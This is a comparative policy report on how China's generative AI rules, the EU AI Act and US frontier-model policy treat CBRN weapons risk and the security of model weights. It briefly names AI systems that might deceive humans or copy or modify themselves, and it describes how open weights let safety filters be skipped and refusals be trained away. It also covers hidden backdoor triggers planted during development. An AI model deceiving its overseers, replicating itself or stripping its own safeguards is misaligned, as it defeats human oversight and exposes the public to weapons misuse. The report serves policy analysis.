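# How China's generative AI rules, the EU AI Act and US frontier-model policy treat model security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

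## What the three systems regulate and how to compare them

China, the European Union and the United States all have rules or policies for advanced AI models, but each started from a different concern. Chinese regulators began with what AI services show the public, and their Interim Measures of 2023 govern services such as chatbots. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates the uses of AI, but it also places separate duties on the makers of models that carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. US federal policy on such models grew out of national security concerns, starting with an executive order of October 2023. Documents from all three governments now cover, though unevenly, the risk that someone uses a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the risk that someone steals a model or tampers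 with it.

The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. American officials more often say "frontier model". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, defines this as a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its time. That threshold changes as models improve, so each law has to set its own. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished product. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

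### How a model could matter for weapons

The simplest way a model could help is by giving advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts, describes models that explain procedures, help with planning and work out why an experiment failed. Much of this information is already on the internet, but a model saves the user from searching for it and fits the answer to their situation. General-purpose models can now also operate specialised biology tools, which are models trained on biological data to design proteins and other molecules. Users can do this through an ordinary chat window, so the tools are open to people without the training to use them directly. A survey of 375 of these tools, cited in the same report, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

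On tests of knowledge, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, set questions on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models have far surpassed the experts' score in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry.

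It is much less clear whether this kind of knowledge leads to success in the laboratory. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet, but the two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. Many readers concluded that hands-on skill was the real barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step on a computer, and the original count was that 56 of the 60 people who reached this step with AI help had passed it. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high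 as 41%, rather than the roughly 21% implied by the original count, and bad advice from the models probably explains some of the failures. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

It may also be a mistake to focus on novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Experts still disagree on whether models mainly help skilled people work faster or enable unskilled people to attempt the work. Both groups still face the material barriers of equipment, controlled ingredients and difficult procedures.

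During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against weapons-related requests. OpenAI and Anthropic did so as a precaution, without definitive proof of danger, and Google DeepMind did so after a model reached an early warning threshold. Most of the public evidence concerns biology, and evaluators have given chemistry less attention, although policies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

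### What goes when the weights go

The developer of a closed model protects it in two layers, by training it to refuse certain requests and by running separate filters on its inputs and outputs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, examines the layers separately in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), because either can fail while the other works. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine avoids the filters, which run on the developer's servers. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more work, but further training on a modest set of harmful examples can do it. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, close an account or push out a fix.

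Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them openly. A hosting site can take the model down, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Some developers have therefore tried to build protection into the weights, such as by removing dangerous material from the training data. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found this ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. Nobody has yet shown that such methods withstand a determined attacker.

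Theft has the same effect, except that a thief is likely to want the strongest model. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights, but RAND's study counted 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also set out five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. Present data centres may be unable to withstand that last group, and some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years.

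An intruder or insider could also tamper with a model during development so that a hidden trigger changes its behavior. Researchers have built simple examples in experiments, but it is unknown how feasible such an attack would be against a real developer.

Protecting the weights therefore matters for CBRN risk too, because it keeps the other safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, this protection matters only until release. After that, the developer can rely only on the measures it took beforehand.

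### Four meanings of "security", and one Chinese word

"Security" appears in the titles of laws, agencies and standards in all three systems, with at least four meanings. National security concerns threats to the state and its population, and includes testing whether a model could help with a biological attack. Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data in general. Model security is narrower and means protecting a model's weights, and the systems developers use to build them, from theft, leaks and tampering. The fourth meaning is control of political content, where the supposed threat is what a model might write. Work on one of these may do nothing for another. For example, a filter that blocks criticism of the Chinese Communist Party does not stop anyone from breaking into a server.

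The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", depending on context. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) points out that it groups the extreme risks English speakers associate with "AI safety" with much broader concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content. Translators differ on which English word to use. The official English title of the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, a central document for Chinese chatbots, begins "Basic security requirements". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "Basic Safety Requirements" in its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, because, the translator explains, the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

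Either title can mislead, since readers may take "security" to mean rules on guarding the weights and "safety" to mean rules on catastrophic risk. The standard also belongs to a series called "Cybersecurity Technology", but in a note on an earlier draft, CSET described its main purpose as preventing content that the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of one-party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) counts 31 risks in the final version, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top.

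*Anquan* can also refer to public safety rather than censorship. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, and listed this alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, since the same document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. China Media Project is more sceptical of claims that Chinese and Western views are converging, and warns that political control still comes first. Sheehan and China Media Project are interpreting different documents, so both may be right about the ones they read. Readers can tell what a Chinese text covers from its list of risks and duties, but not from its title alone.

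### Which instruments bind, and whom

The three systems also use instruments of very different force, and a voluntary document can easily look like law in a news report.

| System | Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation, such as the AI Act | Parliament and Council | Everyone within its scope, directly, in all member states |
| EU | Code of practice | Experts, in a process run by the AI Office | Nobody by itself; providers may use it to show that they obey the Act |
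| US | Federal or state statute | Congress or a state legislature | The companies and people it covers |
| US | Executive order | The President | Federal officials and agencies; companies mostly indirectly |
| US | Voluntary agreement | An agency and a developer | The parties, as far as they have agreed |
| China | Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The companies and people it covers |
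| China | Departmental measures | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other departments | The companies and people they cover, within limits set by higher law |
| China | National standard | State standards bodies | Companies, if mandatory (code GB); formally nobody, if recommended (GB/T) |
| China | Framework | Usually the standards committee TC260 | Nobody |

The EU has the simplest arrangement. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes effect without national legislation and applies to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. A provider that refuses to sign the July 2025 Code of Practice must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. The Code is separate from the AI Pact, which the European Commission's *AI Act* describes as a voluntary initiative to bring companies into line with the Act's key obligations.

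In the United States, executive orders cause the most confusion. They are directed at officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", according to a 1957 congressional study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). An order has the force of law only when the President is using a power he already holds (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders*). It can still affect a developer if it tells an agency to use authority that Congress has granted. But the next President can revoke it with a signature, whereas a statute stands until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

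The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks laws above the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, which rank above the rules of individual departments. The Interim Measures on generative AI are departmental rules. They are binding, but Article 91 of the Legislation Law forbids departments to add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order, and Article 11 reserves crimes and their punishment for laws. China has no comprehensive AI statute that could supply a broader basis, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*.

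A rule's legal rank does not always match its practical effect. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law, it added a clause on AI, but the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirement in it. Standards, on the other hand, can influence companies without being mandatory. Under Article 2 of the Standardization Law, in AppInChina's English text, companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state merely "encourages" the use of recommended ones. GB/T 45654-2025 is only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, the procedure by which the CAC assesses and registers a public AI service before launch. CMS also observes that companies commonly treat such standards as an important reference for compliance. A company that wants its chatbot on the market therefore has good reason to follow the standard.

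### Five questions for every rule

Asking the same five questions of each government in each period makes the differences between their rules easier to see. The rules are too different to compare by title or rank alone.

1. Whom does the rule cover? It may apply to a service open to the public, to a model on the market or to a company above a certain size. One developer can fall under Chinese rules because of its chatbot and under EU rules because of the model beneath it.

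2. What triggers a duty? Often it is the amount of computation that went into training, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The amount at which a duty begins is a compute threshold. A public launch, an official's decision or a serious incident can also be the trigger.

3. What must the developer do about CBRN risks? A ban on harmful answers is a weaker demand than a duty to test, before release, whether the model could help someone plan an attack. Some rules contain neither.

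4. What must the developer do to secure the model? General duties to protect networks or customers' data count only as far as they reach the weights and the development systems. It also matters which attackers the developer has to be ready for, since defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

5. Who checks, and who can punish? In China the CAC leads on both. In the EU the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for national security risks, and the power to test a model is not the power to fine its developer or to stop a release.

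## 2021 to 2025: China requires public AI services to pass a security assessment

China's security assessment for chatbots grew out of its rules for the algorithms behind news feeds and shopping apps. On 31 December 2021 the CAC and three other departments issued provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, treats these provisions as the starting point of Chinese AI regulation. They already covered "generative or synthetic-type" algorithms, as DigiChina's translation puts it (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022), although few people outside the industry were using such systems at the time.

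Later rules kept the trigger and the procedure from these provisions. A service triggers the requirements if it has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that people could use it to spread views or to organise. The provider must carry out a security assessment and, within ten working days of starting the service, file a description of its algorithm and a self-assessment report with the regulator. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number.

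A second set of rules followed for "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for technology that generates or alters text, voices, images and video. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force from 10 January 2023, extended filing to the companies that supply the underlying technology. App stores also had to check a service's assessment and filing, so a provider that skipped them risked removal. In June 2023, before China had a rule written for language models, the CAC published its first list of filings under these provisions. The list had 41 entries, including a large language model from Baidu, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023).

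### From the April 2023 draft to the final Measures

The CAC circulated a draft of that rule on 11 April 2023. On 10 July, it and six other departments issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

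| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mentions research and development; no exemption | Services to the public in mainland China; non-public use exempt |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable |
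| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true and accurate | "Effective measures" to improve the data |
| Prohibited output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Provider must stop it, correct the model and report it; no deadline |
| Users' identity | Provider must require real identity information | No such clause |
| Fine where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in grave cases | None |

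Most of the changes from the draft favoured developers. Cai's (2023) article-by-article comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, describes the final duties as more restrained and the tone as more encouraging to the industry. Some of the draft's requirements would have been impossible to meet, because no developer can guarantee that a language model's answers are always true.

The draft required providers to cut off users for a list of abuses that included writing malicious software. The final Measures dropped that example and refer only to "illegal activities". The phrase is broad enough to include work on a weapon, but it does not require providers to look for any particular danger.

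### What the Interim Measures require

The Measures cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other companies build on. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Coverage does not depend on how much computation went into a model. A company could train a model far more capable than any on the market and use it internally, and the Measures would not apply until it opened a service to the public.

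Article 4 prohibits services from producing content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, as well as content involving separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property, privacy and business secrets. Providers are legally responsible, as content producers, for what their models generate. When they discover illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report it to the authorities.

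Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources for training. They must not infringe intellectual property, and they need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. If inspectors ask, providers must explain where their training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. This lets officials look into the development process, although the duty starts only when a provider offers a service to the public.

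Article 17 of the Measures requires the assessment and filing under the same condition as the recommendation rules. The Measures do not define "public opinion properties", but it is hard to argue that a general-purpose chatbot open to everyone falls outside the phrase. Older rules on internet services also require a new assessment after certain events. According to Mondaq, which publishes law-firm commentary, these include a marked growth in users, the spread of unlawful information that existing safeguards could not contain, and a written request from the local internet regulator or police.

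The draft Measures included the words "before using generative AI products to provide services to the public", but the final Article 17 does not. The recommendation rules that Article 17 refers to allow providers to file shortly after launch. The requirement to file before launch therefore comes more from how the CAC runs the procedure than from the wording of the Measures.

### The test a provider has to pass

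The Measures do not define a pass. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set numerical criteria on 29 February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, translated into English as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. Its English version is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the drafters of the standard, so some of the companies being assessed helped write the requirements. Both documents support filing, but neither is mandatory.

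Both rest on the same list of 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, violence or pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or harm to health;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information.

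The provider first prepares a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It should update the library weekly. It also needs three banks of test questions, updated monthly. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, the second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses all sensitive questions.

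The provider then tests its training data and its model:

| What is tested | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
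| Answers to risk questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 2025 standard applies the data checks separately to text, images, audio and video. People and software each check the model's answers, and at least 90% must pass each check. The main text contains this pass rate and the 5% limit for data sources. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods.

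An imaginary company has a text-only chatbot in Chinese and a training set of 10 million documents. The training data passes if staff find at most 160 bad documents in a sample of 4,000 and software flags at most 20,000 in a sample of a million. Suppose it does. The company then asks the model 1,000 risk questions, and staff and software each judge 930 of the answers clean, so the model passes with 93%. It also passes the next test by refusing 288, or 96%, of 300 questions that it should refuse. But it refuses 18, or 6%, of 300 questions that it should answer, and fails for excessive caution. The company has to make the model more willing to discuss topics such as Chinese history without losing more than three of the 288 correct refusals.

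Under TC260-003, the company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside body. Three people sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of its legal part. The company submits the report to the regulator with its filing. A model that misses some requirements does not fail automatically, because the company can report that it "partially" meets them and explain what it plans to do. The document lets the authorities decide whether that is good enough.

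### What the test covers on weapons and model protection

TC260-003 mentions biological and chemical weapons once, in its general provisions, and does not mention radiological or nuclear weapons. The relevant paragraph tells providers to pay attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also tells them to focus on the danger that someone uses generative AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons".

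That paragraph did not create a testing requirement, because it is in chapter 4 of the document and the assessment covers chapters 5 to 8. None of the 31 risks is about weapons, so a provider could complete every required step without asking its model about pathogens or nerve agents.

The national standard dropped the remark. It was already missing from the general section of the draft that officials published for comment on 17 May 2024, eleven weeks after TC260-003 (State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)). The final standard of 2025 mentions neither biological nor chemical weapons and gives no reason for the omission. The reason may be that a standard needs requirements an assessor can check, and an instruction to "pay close attention" is too vague to check. The subject moved to the AI Safety Governance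 Frameworks, voluntary documents first published in September 2024.

A provider could still put weapons questions in its own bank, perhaps under "endangering national security" or content that other laws prohibit, but they would have little effect on the score. If 50 of the 2,000 risk questions were about weapons, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model that gave usable instructions for all 25 but answered everything else properly would score 97.5%, well above the pass mark.

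The duties on protecting the model are more concrete, but they stop short of theft:

| Measure | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the training systems from those that serve users | Yes | Yes, physically or by network controls |
| Audit development software for vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Watch users' input for attacks | Yes | Yes, now including data theft and adversarial attacks |
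| Check the model for hidden backdoors | No | Yes, regularly |
| Assess the supply chain for chips and software | Yes | No |
| Chips that verify their own start-up software | Recommended | No |
| Protect the weights against theft | No | No |

The backdoor check is the most useful addition because it addresses tampering during development. Separating the systems may also make it harder for an intruder to reach the training environment from the public service, though the stated purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access. But the standard does not require providers to encrypt the weights, limit which employees can copy them or prepare for any particular class of attacker. China's general cybersecurity law requires companies to protect their networks, including AI developers' servers, but it does not specify stronger protection for model weights.

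### Filings and penalties

Many services have completed the procedure. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 completed filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them in that year. Ten months later the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November 2026.

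The notice also counts 955 registrations, which local internet offices handle for applications that call an already filed model directly, for instance through a programming interface. A shop that builds a customer-service assistant on a filed model would normally need only this lighter step. Whether filed or registered, an application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. The notice does not give the number of refused or withdrawn applications, so its totals do not show how hard it is for a service to pass.

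The Interim Measures set no fines. Under Article 21, the authorities apply other legislation, including the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases suspend the service. Police and prosecutors can take over if the conduct is an offence. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

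Under the older rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider that fails to file can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but only if it refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious. A provider that used false documents to obtain its filing can lose the filing and be fined in the same range.

The Cybersecurity Law allows much larger fines. Its revised version, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for failing to stop prohibited content from 500,000 to 10 million yuan, though the highest fines apply only when the consequences are especially serious. The law's new clause on AI added no duty, so the higher fines only strengthen existing rules on content and networks. A company that never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would not, for that reason alone, have broken any of the rules described here.

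### Content control or a gate for other tests

Critics can argue from the list of 31 risks that China's security assessment is a test of censorship. CSET's translators made much the same point about the 2024 draft. In their note on the final standard, they add that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

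Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the opposing case in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*. Jia concedes that the effect of TC260-003 depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it, but notes that it was the first time a national body in China had specified what an algorithm safety assessment should examine and by what standard. Jia expects the authorities to supplement and adjust it as they learn from using it. A Jia Kai is also among the listed drafters of TC260-003, so the author may not be neutral.

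This argument has considerable merit. Companies already maintain question banks, prepare assessment reports for the regulator and repeat the assessment after important updates. Regulators have handled more than a thousand filings. China can add a 32nd risk to its list by revising one standard, while a government starting from nothing would need years to build this system.

A useful weapons test would require more than adding an item to the list, however. A 90% pass rate makes sense for offensive remarks, where one lapse does limited harm, but one correct set of instructions for a pathogen could be too many. The present questions check whether a model produces forbidden content, but testing whether it could help someone through a long laboratory project takes specialists and different methods, and a company that writes and marks its own questions may have neither. The assessment would also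 have to cover models that the public cannot use, which are now exempt. The CAC could add a weapons test through its filing system, but at the end of 2025 the standard used for filing did not contain one.

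## October 2023 to January 2025: the first US order on frontier models

Weapons risks and the protection of model weights, which China's filing tests largely leave out, were central to the first US order on frontier models. President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, printed in the Federal Register (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order covered subjects from visas to civil rights. Its duties for AI developers were in section 4, which required developers of very large models to send the government information, but not to get permission before training or releasing a model.

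The order calls these models "dual-use foundation models". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's first example is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The others are enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards.

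### What developers had to report

To bind companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. According to the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2024), the act lets the President obtain information from companies, including for studies of industry's capabilities.

Section 4.2 gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or had shown that they intended to. The companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to state who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and digital measures protected the weights.

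The reports also had to include the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers act as attackers to find a model's flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on this testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model could help non-state actors develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This interim requirement also covered tests for cyberattacks, self-replication and the use of software to influence events, but not for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

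The order required companies only to disclose information. It set no minimum protection for weights, and a company that had not tested its models for biological weapons risks had no results to report. Officials would still learn how each company protected its weights.

### The thresholds

The order required Commerce to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered and to update the definition regularly. It also set interim thresholds, which Commerce proposed changing in September 2024.

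| What triggers a report | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Having a computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links above 100 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 Gbit/s; no need to be in one data centre |

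The general threshold is 1,000 times the biological one. Engineers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (small units of training data). By that estimate, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 1.7 trillion. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about 11.6 days for the first model and 17 minutes for the second. Real training takes longer because clusters run below that maximum.

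The order does not explain why the biological threshold is lower. The likely reason is that models trained on genetic or protein sequences are much smaller than chatbots but deal with a subject closer to weapons work. Commerce estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations was more than developers had used for "all or virtually all" models then in use, so a single threshold at that level would have missed the biological tools.

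The lower threshold does not fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model very well. A model with 10 billion parameters trained only on protein sequences has fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in the definition, and its data are hardly broad. Its developer could have argued that the definition did not cover it, however much computation its training used.

### The CBRN section

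Section 4.4 covered CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It instructed government departments and placed no duties on developers.

The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons. It had to consult AI companies and outside testers, identify the types of model that might present a risk, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee their training, release and use. The department's report is dated 26 April 2024, one day before the deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls at the Department of Commerce, summarised the report in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to that summary, the report found that advances in AI may make it easier for both states and non-state actors to develop weapons of mass destruction.

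The order gave the Department of Defense 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government. The study was to assess how AI could increase biological risks, especially through models trained on biological data, and how it could reduce them. It was also to examine the national security implications of training models on pathogen data and other biological datasets that the government owns, hosts or funds. The order also required agencies to review their data for material that could help with CBRN weapons, including if used to train AI.

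The section also required the White House science office to create a framework encouraging makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and required agencies that fund life-science research to make buying from suppliers that screen a condition of their grants. These measures addressed the stage when someone already has a model's advice and needs the physical material.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

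Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. On 11 September 2024 it published a proposed rule that would have required regular reporting.

Any American company, other organisation or individual would have had to notify BIS each quarter of training runs or clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions about training, the protection of weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

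BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It put the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The companies' answers would be confidential.

Much of BIS's justification for the rule was about military supply, as the Defense Production Act's purpose required. BIS argued that makers of military equipment would need these models to stay competitive, so the government had to know whether the models were available, reliable and safe from attack. BIS also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use a model to develop weapons. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

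### Classified tests for nuclear and biological risks

Companies cannot fully test a model for nuclear risks alone, because some of the knowledge needed to judge its answers is secret. Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, which the original order had called for, assigned this testing to government agencies. The memorandum bound agencies, but testing remained voluntary for developers (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2024).

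The AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that later became CAISI, was to lead unclassified testing of models before release, including for biological and chemical weapons risks. It had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation".

The Department of Energy, which manages the US nuclear weapons stockpile, had 120 days to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Its facilities had to be able to use classified information about threats and weapons. It had 180 days to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, and had to finish that evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model. Where appropriate, the testers would also retrain the model to see what it could do if someone modified it.

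Plans for classified chemical and biological testing were less advanced. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a roadmap, and the Department of Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. This is difficult because a convincing test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may require some of the same work as making one.

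To address theft, the memorandum directed intelligence and other agencies to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt or compromise, and to reduce the risks at those points. It set no security requirements for developers.

### Export controls on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule went further than the order by creating the first US export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Much of the rule concerned advanced chips. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It was binding under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

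BIS gave two reasons for controlling the weights themselves. The first was that anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. The second was that a thief can copy them and instantly send them anywhere, so a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do.

Under the rule, an imaginary American company with a closed model above the threshold would have faced these restrictions:

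| What the company wants to do | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Store the weights in its own data centre in France or Brazil | No licence needed if it meets security conditions |
| Send the weights to a Brazilian company | Licence needed, and officials would normally refuse it |
| Send the weights to China | Licence needed, and officials would normally refuse it |
| Let Brazilian customers use the model over the internet | No new restriction |
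| Publish the weights for anyone to download | No licence needed |

France was one of 18 favoured destinations, mostly close US allies. Firms headquartered in those destinations or the United States could also hold weights in most other countries, but not in China or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also applied to many foreign models, since it covered weights produced with chips made using American technology.

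The rule exempted published weights, even though publishing them gives every adversary the access that the rule was supposed to prevent. BIS said that no known open-weight model had yet crossed the threshold, and that for now the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal it. The control would therefore have loosened as open models improved.

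The rule would have required security measures for storing these weights in many places abroad. It did not apply to developers that kept their weights on US servers, though a foreign intelligence service might try to steal those weights too.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the new requirements burdensome and argued that they would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised to repeal it formally later.

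The announcement did not legally end the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office on 12 May 2026, found that the rule was still in effect a year later. GAO also concluded that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters to keep assessing their transactions, because the government has five years to act on a violation.

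Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to a blog post, Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), which connects the rule with the plan to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the formal repeal came late in 2026. The repeal appears to be part of a rule on chips that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the same exemption as Gayed for US-headquartered firms in five countries.

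### Is training compute a good trigger?

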